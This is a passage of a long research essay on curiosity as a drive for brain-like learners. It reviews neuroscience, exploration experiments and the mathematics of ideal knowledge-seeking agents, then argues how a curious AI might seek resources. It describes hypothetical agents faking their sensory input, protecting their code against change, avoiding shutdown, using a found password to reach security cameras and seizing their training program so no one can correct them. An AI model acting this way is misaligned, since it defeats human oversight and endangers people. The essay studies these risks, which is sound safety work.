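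A curiosity drive could come from innate circuits or from the way the cortex is organised, and an engineer who copied only the learning subsystem would need to know which. The macaque results suggest that both contribute. The researchers recorded from 17 other regions to find where the zona incerta gets its information. Neurons that both predicted and responded to novelty were most common in a part of the temporal cortex involved in recognising objects, where they made up 64 of 932. Their signals also came earlier than those in the zona incerta. This fits with the fact that an animal can only tell that a picture is new if it remembers the old ones, and such memories have to be learned.

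The urge to investigate new things may depend on evolutionarily older parts of the brain. *The zona incerta in control of novelty seeking* (2022) describes the zona incerta as relatively well conserved in evolution, with inputs from much of the cortex and strong connections to the parts of the brainstem that control action. Mice seem to have a similar arrangement. *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior* (2021) reports that inhibitory neurons in the zona incerta are essential for a mouse's decision to investigate an object or another mouse, and that a region of the frontal cortex excites them. If the drive works this way, a copy of the cortex alone might be able to tell new things from old ones without having any urge to investigate them.

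That conclusion is still a guess. Silencing a region shows that the signal passes through it, but not that it starts there. The cortex also has plenty of its own sensitivity to surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues' 2023 review cites recordings from 22 regions of the macaque brain. In each region, at least a few per cent of neurons responded more strongly to surprising pictures.

The review also argues that the brain does not simply add curiosity to other rewards, although most designers do. In macaques choosing whether to give up some reward to learn a gamble's result early, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded independently to the reward and to the information. The reviewers think the brain may learn separately what would satisfy curiosity and what would bring food, and weigh the two only when it acts.

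Brain scans of people haven't settled whether curiosity shares circuitry with other motives. *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* cites work in which curiosity and hunger both activated the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry. But *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli* reports no sign of shared activity for curiosity and money in people watching magic tricks. Neither result is decisive, because a scan averages over huge numbers of neurons. Two motives could activate the same area through different cells, or share a few cells whose activity the scan doesn't detect.

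### Learning progress and the monsters' food

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) studied which curiosity reward people follow when they can choose what to learn. In an online experiment, 382 people guessed which of two foods each cartoon monster liked. The monsters came in four families. In the first, only one feature varied, such as the size of the monster's flame, and it determined the answer. The second family varied in two features, but only one mattered. In the third, the answer depended on both features together. In the fourth, the computer picked the food at random every time, so there was nothing to learn.

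After 15 required guesses on each family, each player made 250 more, choosing a family before each one. The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families, because there would be a test. The other 186 could choose as they liked. The table shows how each group divided its guesses.

| Monster family | Free to choose | Preparing for a test |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33.0% | 20.6% |
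| Two features, one irrelevant | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Two features combined | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

An agent rewarded for prediction error would have ended up choosing the random family. People who were free to choose gave it slightly less than a quarter of their guesses, about the share expected by chance, and favoured the easiest family. Among the participants, those preparing for a test spent the most time on the random family, presumably because they kept trying to find a rule.

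The researchers then tried to predict each person's choices from two quantities: the share of the last 15 guesses on a family that were right, and how much that share had changed between the earlier and later guesses, which is a simple measure of learning progress. Using both quantities predicted choices best for 74% of the free group and 71% of the test group. Among people whose choices mainly followed their progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those drawn mainly to whatever they got wrong.

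This is good evidence that progress affects what people choose, but weaker evidence that people seek it. In both groups, the weight on progress averaged close to zero and varied widely from person to person, so many people must have moved away from families they were getting better at. Cause and effect could also be reversed in the link with mastery, because people who learn quickly have more progress to follow.

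Poli, Meyer and colleagues found something similar in a different task in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*. People were more likely to stay with a series of events while they were getting better at predicting it. When they moved on, they chose the next series partly by how much progress they expected to make and partly by how unfamiliar it looked. But it isn't clear that the two experiments support the same mechanism. *The Curious U* points out that the theory has no agreed formula for learning progress, and that the term is used for several quite different calculations.

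### People with a noisy television

The noise in a random monster family has little variety, because the same few monsters keep appearing. The television that traps artificial agents shows something different at every press of the button. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an environment closer to that television for 57 people in Switzerland.

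The participants moved through 58 pictures by clicking one of three discs under each. The right six clicks led from the first picture to a prize, and some wrong ones led to a trap whose only exit was back to the start. At the fourth picture, one disc led into a set of 50 pictures, where two of the three discs brought up another of the 50 at random and the third led back out. Everyone had to find a prize five times. They knew there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but they could reach only one, which was chosen at random.

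People who had found the 2-franc prize had a reason to keep looking. They kept returning to the random pictures and searched for as long in the later rounds as in the earlier ones. Some people who had found the 4-franc prize also went back, although they already had the best prize available. They weren't simply lost, since at least 75% of the participants got each link on the route right when asked afterwards to draw the connections between pictures, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route.

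The researchers fitted four learning programs to the choices, three with a curiosity reward and one without. The program rewarded for novelty fitted best, followed by the one rewarded for information gain. A learner driven by information gain would have lost interest once it learned that the 50 pictures came up at random. By the last round, the novelty program correctly predicted more than 60% of individual clicks, compared with 33% for guessing.

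So people can get stuck on noise, at least for a while, which the researchers compare to endless scrolling on social media. But the experiment doesn't show that people do this for the sake of novelty alone. The 2-franc group knew that better prizes existed, and the random pictures were an obvious place to look for them. The 4-franc group is a fairer test, but it had only 17 people, and they spent less time with the random pictures. The winning program has about 30 adjustable numbers, and the researchers call it a summary of behaviour that may not match what happens in the brain.

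Japanese macaques behaved differently in an experiment by Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*. The monkeys had a touchscreen with two buttons and received no reward. Pressing a button made a puppet pop up from behind a hedge. There were three types of button. One put the puppet in nearly the same place every time, another scattered it moderately around a spot that moved after every five presses, and the third put it anywhere. The researchers compared the monkeys' choices with their choices when the buttons only played a sound.

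Seeing the puppet raised the share of presses on the moderate button from 47.5% to 57.1% when the alternative was the predictable button, and from 46.4% to 59.9% when the alternative was the noisiest one. This counts against a simple reward for surprise, which would have favoured the noisiest button. The effect was small, and the first comparison included only eight monkeys and the second only five. The moderate button was also the only one whose pattern occasionally shifted, so the monkeys may have liked the change rather than the level of noise.

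The two results may be compatible. The random region in the Swiss experiment kept showing people different pictures, while the macaques' noisiest button showed the same puppet in different places. A novelty reward could stay high for the pictures and soon fade for the puppet. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people usually choose to learn about the options they are least sure of, but return to what they know better when everything is uncertain. *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* argues that the structure of the environment determines whether high or moderate uncertainty attracts people more. Novelty explains human exploration best in some experiments, and information gain or learning progress does in others. The brain therefore probably uses several of these signals, but no model predicts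 which one will dominate in a new situation.

### Faces and voices

Newborns already follow face-like patterns with their eyes, so they don't have to wait for curiosity to lead them to people. In 1991, Mark Johnson and colleagues moved head-shaped boards slowly past babies in their first hour or so of life. The babies' eyes followed a board with a simple face further than one with the same features jumbled. That year, Johnson and John Morton proposed that newborns have an innate mechanism, probably outside the cortex, that turns them towards anything with roughly the layout of a face. In their account, a second system, in the cortex, then learns what faces look like from the examples this provides. They suggested that the first mechanism uses the superior colliculus, which in Byrnes's account also makes mice run from a dark shape overhead.

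The innate part may be very crude. Francesca Simion and colleagues later found that newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, including some that look nothing like a face. It doesn't need to be precise, because few things near a newborn match such a pattern as well as a parent's face does.

Hearing seems to work in a similar way. Athena Vouloumanos and Janet Werker reported in 2007 that babies one to four days old would suck harder on a dummy to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds with a similar pitch and timing. In their later study with other colleagues, newborns liked rhesus monkey calls as much as speech, while three-month-olds preferred speech. Babies hear voices in the womb, so some of the newborn preference could be learned.

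These biases matter because none of the curiosity formulas has a term for people. Clouds keep changing and are partly predictable, so a baby by a window could earn rewards for novelty or learning progress from them for a long time. Faces would be just as rewarding, and they also respond to the baby. But a learner that started with clouds would get better at noticing small differences between them, which would give it still more to learn there. It might learn a great deal about weather before it took any interest in speech. For a human infant, a slight pull towards faces and voices in the first weeks could be enough to prevent this by directing its curiosity towards people. This argument can't ethically be tested, because that would mean raising a child without the pull.

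The most closely related experiments used monkeys and gave conflicting results. Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that macaques raised for at least six months without seeing a face still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects. In 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that macaques raised by keepers in masks showed no preference for faces and looked instead at hands, which had fed and handled them. If the second result is right, the innate bias toward faces is weak enough for experience to redirect it, and what a young learner attends to depends a good deal on who looks after it.

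### Curiosity alongside other drives

All these people and animals had motives other than curiosity. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's monkeys were working for water and the Swiss participants for money. Iki and colleagues' macaques got nothing for pressing buttons, but hunger, pain and the company of other monkeys had already shaped what they wanted. People with unusual social drives also get hungry and feel pain.

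The other drives also affect curiosity. Some dopamine release in mice is associated with avoiding a new object, apparently because the mouse treats the object as a possible threat. People and animals become less willing to seek information as the chance of punishment rises. People will risk a mild shock to learn how a magic trick works, but there is a limit to how strong a shock they will risk. An artificial agent with curiosity but no pain would lack a comparable restraint, and these experiments cannot show how far it would go to satisfy its curiosity.

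These studies are also short. Most measure about an hour of choices between pictures, made by people or animals whose values had formed long before. They leave open which values a brain-like learner with curiosity as its primary drive would form over months or years of exploring. Researchers cannot find out by removing an animal's other drives at birth, because an animal that felt no hunger or thirst would soon die.

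## Mathematical results on ideal knowledge-seeking agents

Mathematicians can define an agent driven only by curiosity and work out what it would do, although an animal with no other drive would soon die. They usually start from AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised in 2000. In an online introduction, John Aslanides describes AIXI and its variants as attempts to define rational behaviour for an agent that assumes very little about its surroundings and can compute without limit. Nobody can build such an agent, so its guarantees may not hold for a real learner.

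### An agent with unlimited computation

AIXI considers every hypothesis about the world that a computer program can express. Each hypothesis takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the observations that would follow. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The starting weight halves for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses the hypothesis, so one that needs 20 bits starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 30.

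Suppose a kitchen robot that reasons this way finds spoons in the first three drawers it opens. The hypotheses "every drawer holds spoons" and "the first three drawers hold spoons and the fourth holds forks" fit this evidence equally well. Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged, so the simpler one keeps the higher weight. To choose its next action, the robot considers every possible sequence of actions and every observation that could follow. It then takes the first step of the plan with the best average result.

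A knowledge-seeking agent reasons in the same way as AIXI but scores its plans by what it would learn instead of by an extrinsic reward. Exploring is its only aim, so it never has to choose between collecting known rewards and looking for better ones.

### The 2011 agent and noise

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, defined an agent for deterministic worlds, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. The agent adds up the starting weights of all the hypotheses that still fit its history h. If that total is ρ(h), its utility is

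u(h) = −ρ(h)

so it does best by ruling out as much weight as possible.

Suppose the robot has four equally weighted hypotheses about two closed cupboards. Three of them predict plates in the left cupboard and one predicts cups. If the robot opens it, the remaining weight will be 0.75 with probability 0.75 and 0.25 with probability 0.25, for an average of 0.625. Two hypotheses predict pans in the right cupboard and two predict tins, so opening that one always leaves 0.5. The robot opens the right cupboard because doing so leaves less weight on average.

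In a deterministic world, the agent is unsure what it will see next only when its hypotheses disagree, so seeking the least predictable observation is a good way to gain knowledge. Orseau proved that, for certain planning horizons, the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that over time its expected score approaches the best score possible from wherever it has ended up.

The method breaks down when the world involves chance. The agent's overall probability for an observation e is

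ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

where w(ν) is the current weight of hypothesis ν, and ν(e) is the probability that this hypothesis gives to e. The total can be low because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is right, or because the right hypothesis makes e a matter of luck. The agent's utility depends only on the total, so it rewards both equally.

A logarithmic version of the agent scores each observation by its surprisal, so it also has the noisy-TV problem. Even when the agent correctly models the pictures on a television as random, its reward still favors watching them, so better reasoning would not fix the problem.

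In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau acknowledged that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

### Rewarding only changes in belief

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. The expected gain from a single action is

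Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

where the outer sum runs over hypotheses and the inner one over possible observations. The formula measures how far each hypothesis's predictions differ from the agent's overall forecast, so watching a coin is worth nothing if every hypothesis agrees that it is fair. The agent adds up the gains over its whole planning horizon, so it will walk down a dull corridor to reach an unopened door.

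Orseau and colleagues proved that the 2013 agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI generally lacks this ability. Leike and Hutter explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that AIXI learns how well its own policy will perform, but not necessarily what would have happened if it had acted differently.

The 2013 paper also proves that the agent does not count noise as information and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. A trap is a situation where the agent's observations no longer depend on what it does, such as being in a dark cupboard that locks from the outside. A knowledge seeker gives the cupboard no value because it would learn nothing inside, whereas an agent that only wanted to predict well would have a reason to climb in, since it could predict everything that happened there.

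This protection is weaker when the agent doesn't know whether something is a trap. Suppose the robot thinks a door has an even chance of locking behind it for good. Finding out whether the door locks would give it 1 bit of information, and it could learn another 100 bits elsewhere. If it tries the door immediately, it can expect 1 bit plus half of the other 100, or 51. If it leaves the door until last, it gets all 101. An agent following the formula would therefore postpone a dangerous experiment, but not necessarily avoid it.

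Whether something is a trap also doesn't depend on harm to others. If the robot burned down the kitchen but still had plenty to learn from the ruins, the fire would not be a trap.

The mathematics needs care when the agent's world might end. Some hypotheses are programs that stop producing observations, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. Leike and Hutter give an example with two possible worlds. One action reveals which world the agent is in but has a 90% chance of ending it. The other reveals nothing and has a 50% chance of ending it. If the calculation leaves out the missing probability, the logarithmic version of the 2011 agent scores the informative action at 0.432 and the uninformative one at 0.5, so it chooses the uninformative one.

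To remedy this, Leike and Hutter rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The informative action is then worth 1 bit and the other action 0 bits. But the rescaled agent also ignores the 90% chance that there will be no next observation. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites work that interprets the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying and finds that agents whose rewards are all negative become suicidal. So whether an ideal curious agent protects itself can depend on a technical choice about how to score the end of its observations.

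### Knowledge seekers in a maze

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested simplified versions of these agents in mazes of 10 by 10 tiles. At each step, an agent could sense only whether the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that gave out points 75% of the time. Each agent planned six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures. The researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

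In one version, the agents knew the layout of the maze but not where the dispenser was. Once they found it, its random payouts were the only thing they still could not predict. Both versions of the 2011 agent stayed beside the dispenser. The 2013 agent had nothing more to learn, so it wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze.

In another version, the agents also had to learn the maze's layout, and the 2013 agent explored considerably more than the others. In one run it came across the dispenser early, ignored the points and kept exploring. By step 440 it had found more than 90% of the maze. It was also still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because each visit slightly improved its estimate of the chance that the tile would give points.

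An online demonstration of the same agents includes a tile that produces random observations. Both versions of the 2011 agent get stuck there, while the 2013 agent explores as usual. In these tests the agents behave as the theory predicts, but the setting is very easy because the programmers built in knowledge of which kinds of tile existed, so the agents had only the details to learn.

### The delusion box

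A robot that can control its surroundings can also control what reaches its sensors. For example, it could tape a photograph of a tidy kitchen over its camera. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau represent all such tricks with a delusion box, an imaginary device that sits between the world and the agent and runs whatever program the agent gives it. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can make it show anything. Ring and Orseau consider four agents, which differ in what they maximise and how they weigh the future.

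A reward seeker receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if a box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent assumes it would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest once

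P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent whose average reward is 0.5 needs to be 67% sure that the box exists, while one that averages 0.9 needs to be 91% sure.

A goal seeker gets a score of 1 for reaching its goal, halved for every step it takes. It judges success only by what it observes, so it can also score by faking those observations. If the real goal takes 10 steps and the fake takes 3, the agent will choose the fake once the probability that it works exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1%.

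A prediction seeker earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Each mistake rules out possible worlds that hold at least half of the remaining weight, so learning a world with a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ takes about 1,000 mistakes. But the worlds that contain a delusion box might have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰, so about 20 mistakes would convince the agent that there is a box. It would then earn points forever by making the box show a blank screen and predicting that it will see one.

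The knowledge seeker, the 2011 agent, learns nothing from a blank screen. If it wrote the box's program, it already knows what the box will show. Using the box can at most confirm that the box exists. To rule out hypotheses about the world behind it, the agent has to look at the real world. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge seeker will not use the box consistently, which still allows for occasional use.

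In his interview with MIRI, Orseau summed this up by saying that knowledge, unlike reward, cannot be faked. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial aim with this property.

Ring and Orseau's argument has gaps. They call their results "statements" and their reasoning "arguments", and say that they give proofs only where possible. The threshold for the reward seeker follows from a short derivation. The conclusion about the knowledge seeker applies to a version that already knows the true world when it plans. They expect, but do not prove, that a version that is still learning would behave similarly.

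The 2011 paper's setting is also deterministic, so its argument doesn't rule out an agent that ignores the box and watches static instead. Orseau told MIRI that one could well call this self-delusion too. The 2013 agent, which the 2011 paper predates, should avoid both the box and the static, since neither static nor its own program's output would change its beliefs.

### When the agent's own code can change

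The standard mathematics places an agent's reasoning outside the world. The agent can predict that a falling anvil will crush its sensors, but nothing in the world can damage the calculations that choose its actions. A real robot's program, however, is stored on a physical chip, where somebody could alter it.

Ring and Orseau therefore also consider a world that can read and rewrite the agent's code. At each step, the agent chooses an action, a program for the delusion box and the next version of its code, but the world determines the code that actually runs. An agent effectively dies when its code is changed so that it no longer pursues its original aim. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which earns 1 point for every step its code remains unchanged.

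They argue that the reward seeker becomes equivalent to the survival agent. In their simple case, the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show zeros. The reward seeker can use the box to get maximum reward indefinitely while its code is intact, but the rewards stop if the simpleton replaces it. It therefore earns full reward only by keeping its code intact, and keeping its code intact is enough to let it do so.

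The prediction seeker also behaves much like the survival agent, but it cannot see the world while using the box. To avoid danger it would have to look outside the box, which would lead to prediction errors. The goal seeker's behaviour depends on its goal. It might first find a safe place to use the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest it could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

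The knowledge seeker also has a reason to protect its code, because an agent with too simple a program could not plan experiments. But keeping its code intact does not guarantee that it will learn anything. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a related agent that earns a point whenever an observation surprises it. That agent must be intelligent to be surprised, but it can be intelligent and still observe nothing surprising. It would therefore have to take risks that a pure survival agent would avoid.

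Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes the knowledge seeker "somewhat more timorous", but they do not calculate by how much. They conclude that such an agent may be best suited for building an artificial general intelligence, since it neither deceives itself nor lives only to survive. That conclusion concerns whether the agent pursues its intended aim. Their model contains no people, so it cannot show whether we would want an agent with that aim.

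The argument gives some support to the idea that curiosity leads to self-preservation. This support is more direct than that from the Atari experiments, because the agent faces a permanent loss instead of a return to the opening screen. The argument does not cover gathering resources. Hayashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argues that a variant of AIXI would seek power out of curiosity as well as for reward. But Hayashi's framework also gives the agent a drive to keep control over its surroundings, so the conclusion may not hold for an agent that values only information.

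### Exploring enough to be destroyed

The best-known theorem about the danger of exploration, from Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), concerns reward-seeking agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable world. In any such world, the agent eventually does almost as well as any agent could from the same position.

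The theorem's one assumption, called No Heaven, is that no course of action in the agent's actual world leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, the probability is 1 that it either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity with at least some fixed chance of causing it.

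If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. It leaves a chess program no worse off, but a person who cannot get hold of anything dangerous, even a pen, has lost much ordinary freedom.

The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose a robot has pressed a red button three times, with no benefit, and never presses it again. Some computable world is like the real one except that a fourth press brings maximal reward forever. The robot's experience would be the same in both worlds, so it would miss that reward in the second one. That contradicts the guarantee that it does well in every computable world, so it must press the button a fourth time. The same reasoning applies to the fifth press, and to any longer sequence of actions that a program can describe.

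Suppose one of those sequences has a 1% chance of destroying the robot each time the robot tries it. The robot's chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the opportunity keeps coming up, the chance of surviving forever is zero.

AIXI can avoid this fate because it lacks the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always earns 0.5. The other earns nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will never pay. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent has tried it at step 100 and got nothing, another attempt is worth no more than about 0.455, so the agent stops trying and takes the certain 0.5, even though the second action may eventually pay 1.

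The theorem does not directly apply to a pure knowledge seeker. The guarantee, the No Heaven assumption and the imagined paradise all concern reward, which the 2013 agent does not collect. The agent's formula also includes what it would fail to learn if it were destroyed. If its initial uncertainty is finite, the total information it can gain is also finite, so no button can provide an endless supply. Someone might still prove a similar theorem for some knowledge seekers.

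This exemption does not cover agents that use curiosity to find reward, which is closer to how designers usually use a curiosity reward. BayesExp, designed by Tor Lattimore, pursues reward most of the time. When it expects to learn enough, it switches for a limited period to exploring as the 2013 agent does. Another agent, Inq, is similar but chooses at random when to explore, with a higher chance when there is more to learn. Both meet a version of the optimality guarantee, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that exploration will eventually destroy or incapacitate them.

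The theorem includes no time limit, however, and brain-like learners are unlikely to satisfy its guarantee. In the comments on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen's post about the work, a reader objected that someone who knows the laws of physics won't change tomorrow can do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen agreed that a good policy exists for the real world, but replied that an agent with realistic uncertainty must still either give up knowledge or risk destruction. Another reader compared the agent to a toddler, who would investigate electrical sockets and moving cars if adults didn't intervene.

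Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that explores by letting a trusted mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. This works only if the mentor can be trusted not to do anything disastrous.

### Learners with limited computation

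All these ideal agents need more computation than any machine could provide. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) notes that no program can calculate AIXI's choices or the starting weights it gives to hypotheses. Leike and Hutter showed that, for a finite planning horizon, a program can produce a provisional choice for a knowledge seeker and keep revising it until it settles on one that is nearly optimal, but nobody can know when it has settled. To find an exactly optimal choice, their method needs a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general.

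Aslanides and colleagues calculate that even a simplified maze, a 6-by-6 grid with only two kinds of tile, has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many for their program to store as separate hypotheses. A real learner has to leave out almost every possible hypothesis about the world, very likely including the true one. The proofs about the 2013 agent, however, assume that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers.

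An agent with limited computation can also learn by working out the consequences of what it already knows. An ideal agent knows all of these consequences immediately. Once it has the rules of chess, it knows the result of perfect play, so it can learn nothing by playing against itself. A person can know the rules for 40 years and still find surprises in the game. The information gain that Orseau and colleagues define is zero for such discoveries, whereas Schmidhuber's compression progress can reward them.

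The argument about the delusion box is weaker for a brain-like learner. An ideal knowledge seeker ignores the box because it can predict the output of any program it writes. A brain-like learner could write a short program, such as Rule 110, and be unable to predict its millionth row without running it. It could cut itself off from the outside world with an endless supply of patterns or chess problems and keep making real discoveries. Whether it would do so depends on whether its reward function counts those discoveries, and on how they compare with what it could learn outside.

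The same limit makes traps harder for a real learner to avoid. The 2013 agent avoids getting locked in a cupboard because it can work out every consequence of climbing in. A real learner might know that the door has a spring and that the handle is on the outside, but not connect the two facts until the door has closed.

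## Arguments that a curious agent would seek resources and change itself

None of the agents in the experiments could buy a computer, obtain a password or rewrite its own program, so predictions about a curious learner that could do these things have to come from reasoning about how reward functions and value functions work. There are two arguments that such a learner would gather resources: it would see them as a means to discovery, or it would have come to value them for their own sake.

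Suppose the kitchen robot has become as capable as a good scientist. It studies sourdough in a bread company's test kitchen, and its only reward is for learning progress. It has one camera, one oven and one computer for simulations, and it can send emails and order supplies.

### Resources as a means to discovery

With this equipment, the robot makes discoveries worth 10 points a day. It could instead spend five days getting a second computer and some sensors, learning nothing, and then earn 20 points a day. Over T days, carrying on earns 10T and upgrading earns 20(T − 5), so upgrading is better whenever T is more than 10. Over 30 days, the totals are 300 and 500. If every further five days spent getting equipment doubled the rate again, the robot could earn at most 1,600 points in those 30 days, which it could do by spending the first 20 getting equipment.

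The robot gets no reward for owning computers, so it will want them only if several conditions hold. More equipment must speed up discovery, and the robot must be able to foresee this. It must count rewards far enough into the future. No other part of its reward function, such as a penalty for spending money, can outweigh the gain. There must also be plenty left to discover. If sourdough offered only 200 points' worth of discoveries and the robot could study nothing else, it would collect all 200 within 30 days under either plan and have no reason to upgrade.

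In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes a hypothetical agent so curious about patterns in the digits of π that it covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more digits, wiping out humanity in the process. Because the digits never end, more computers would always let it calculate more.

Whether the digits keep earning a reward depends on the formula, which Byrnes doesn't specify. If the agent's predictor treats all ten digits as equally likely, every new digit carries 3.32 bits of surprisal, however many the agent has already seen. Under a reward for compression progress, new digits would stop earning anything once the agent found a short program that generates π, because it could then store them in almost no extra space, leaving nothing more to compress. To earn more, it would have to find something harder, such as an unexpected regularity, and it might find very few.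 The example therefore fits a reward for surprise or novelty better than one for compression progress.

An agent rewarded for compression progress would still have some use for computing power. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, measure data by the length of the shortest program that can reproduce it within a given running time. More time never makes that program longer, and sometimes permits a much shorter one. They consider three sets of assumptions about what data the world contains. But under two of them, the chance of finding another much shorter program falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and under the third it is practically zero from the start. This suggests that a robot that has stopped making progress on one dough should look for new data before buying more processors.

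Byrnes lists other things that help with almost any long-term goal, including avoiding shutdown, preventing changes to one's goals, gaining money and influence, and making copies of oneself. His human example is someone old and sick who refuses to die before finishing a novel. A curious agent would have more reason to pursue some of these than others. An agent that wants to cure cancer can leave the work to a copy, but a curiosity reward depends on what the agent itself learns. Copies would therefore help the robot only as assistants that reported back to it, while a shutdown would stop it from discovering anything more.

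### A learned taste for resources

In a 2016 talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses that different agents share strategies here, not goals. Someone flying to Toronto and someone flying to Tokyo may both take an Uber to the airport, but neither takes the ride for its own sake. Likewise, the robot in the first argument would give up its computers as soon as they stopped helping it learn.

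Its value function could change that. During training, the robot's highest-reward days often came after somebody fitted a new sensor, unlocked a storeroom, gave it more computing time or left it alone for a few hours. Temporal-difference learning passes value back to whatever came before a reward, as it did with the toddler's biscuit tin. After enough of these days, the value function will assign high value to sensors, access, computing power and freedom from interruption, even though the reward function includes none of them.

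Now the robot finds the password for the building's 500 security cameras. The cameras show empty corridors and would teach it almost nothing, so a robot that worked this out would leave them alone. But every new camera so far has led to discoveries, so the value function may still rate the plan to access them highly. Byrnes explains that a value function evaluates an unfamiliar plan by matching parts of it to earlier thoughts, and that many value functions fit the same history of rewards but give different values in new cases.

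A value function can also credit the wrong thing, as people do when they form superstitions. If the same technician always fitted the sensors, the robot might come to value the technician instead. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its specified objective, because of approximation, estimation and optimization errors. That is a reason to expect some mismatch between what the robot values and what its designers rewarded, but not in any particular direction. There is reason to expect a taste for resources in particular because they come before many more kinds of discovery than any one technician or oven does.

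The taste might not last, because people soon drop habits that stop being useful, as someone who always carried an umbrella would after moving to a desert. If the robot rates the cameras at 10 and each disappointment halves that value, the rating falls to 2.5 after two disappointments. Ordinary mistakes of this kind correct themselves. The dangerous plans are those that prevent the correction, such as taking control of the training program so that nobody can interrupt it.

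### What experiments have and have not tested

Experiments support several steps of both arguments, though mostly in small worlds.

| Step | Argument | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reward does not run out | Means | True of prediction error on noise. Rewards for information gain faded once agents knew a small map. |
| Resources bring more discoveries | Both | Mohamed and colleagues' agent gathered wood and stone, which lead to tools. No agent could acquire sensors or computing power. |
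| The agent plans for future discoveries | Means | Sekar and colleagues' agent chose actions by imagining where its models would disagree. |
| The value function gives credit to what comes before a discovery | Taste | Agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* learned to fetch keys, which open new rooms. |
| The agent keeps valuing those things where they are useless | Taste | Other agents have shown goal misgeneralization, but nobody has shown it for curiosity and resources. |
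| The agent prevents people from correcting it | Both | None for agents driven by curiosity. |

Researchers could test much of the rest in a game where the agent must give up exploring time to get a wider view or a faster world model. After training, they would offer it upgrades that revealed nothing new. An agent that wanted upgrades only for the discoveries should turn these down once it understood this, while one that had come to value upgrades for their own sake should take them.

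### Enlarging its own capacity to learn

A robot that can order a second computer might also be able to connect it to its brain, or improve the program it learns with. The same arithmetic would apply, and Yudkowsky includes better cognition among the things useful for almost any goal. A curious agent has an extra reason to want it. A better learner can find patterns in data that a weaker one has to treat as noise, so an upgraded robot would have more to discover in the same kitchen.

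An agent rewarded for prediction error, though, can gain by damaging its predictor if it is able to edit it, because a better predictor brings less reward from the same observations. If the predictor ignored its data and gave each of 100 possible outcomes a probability of 1%, the agent would receive 6.6 bits of reward at every step forever. Rewards for information gain and learning progress don't have this flaw, because a predictor that never changes brings no reward.

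An agent that wants to keep its present aim must also check that its improved version will share that aim. Yudkowsky gives the example of a noughts-and-crosses program that rewrites itself after checking every possible game to confirm that the new version plays perfectly. This works only if the new version is simple enough for the old one to examine completely, which rules out a much more intelligent successor. A cautious agent might therefore prefer to buy external equipment and leave its own mind alone. A brain-like learner that did this could still not entirely avoid the risk of its aim changing, because its values keep changing as it learns.

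### Manufacturing something to discover

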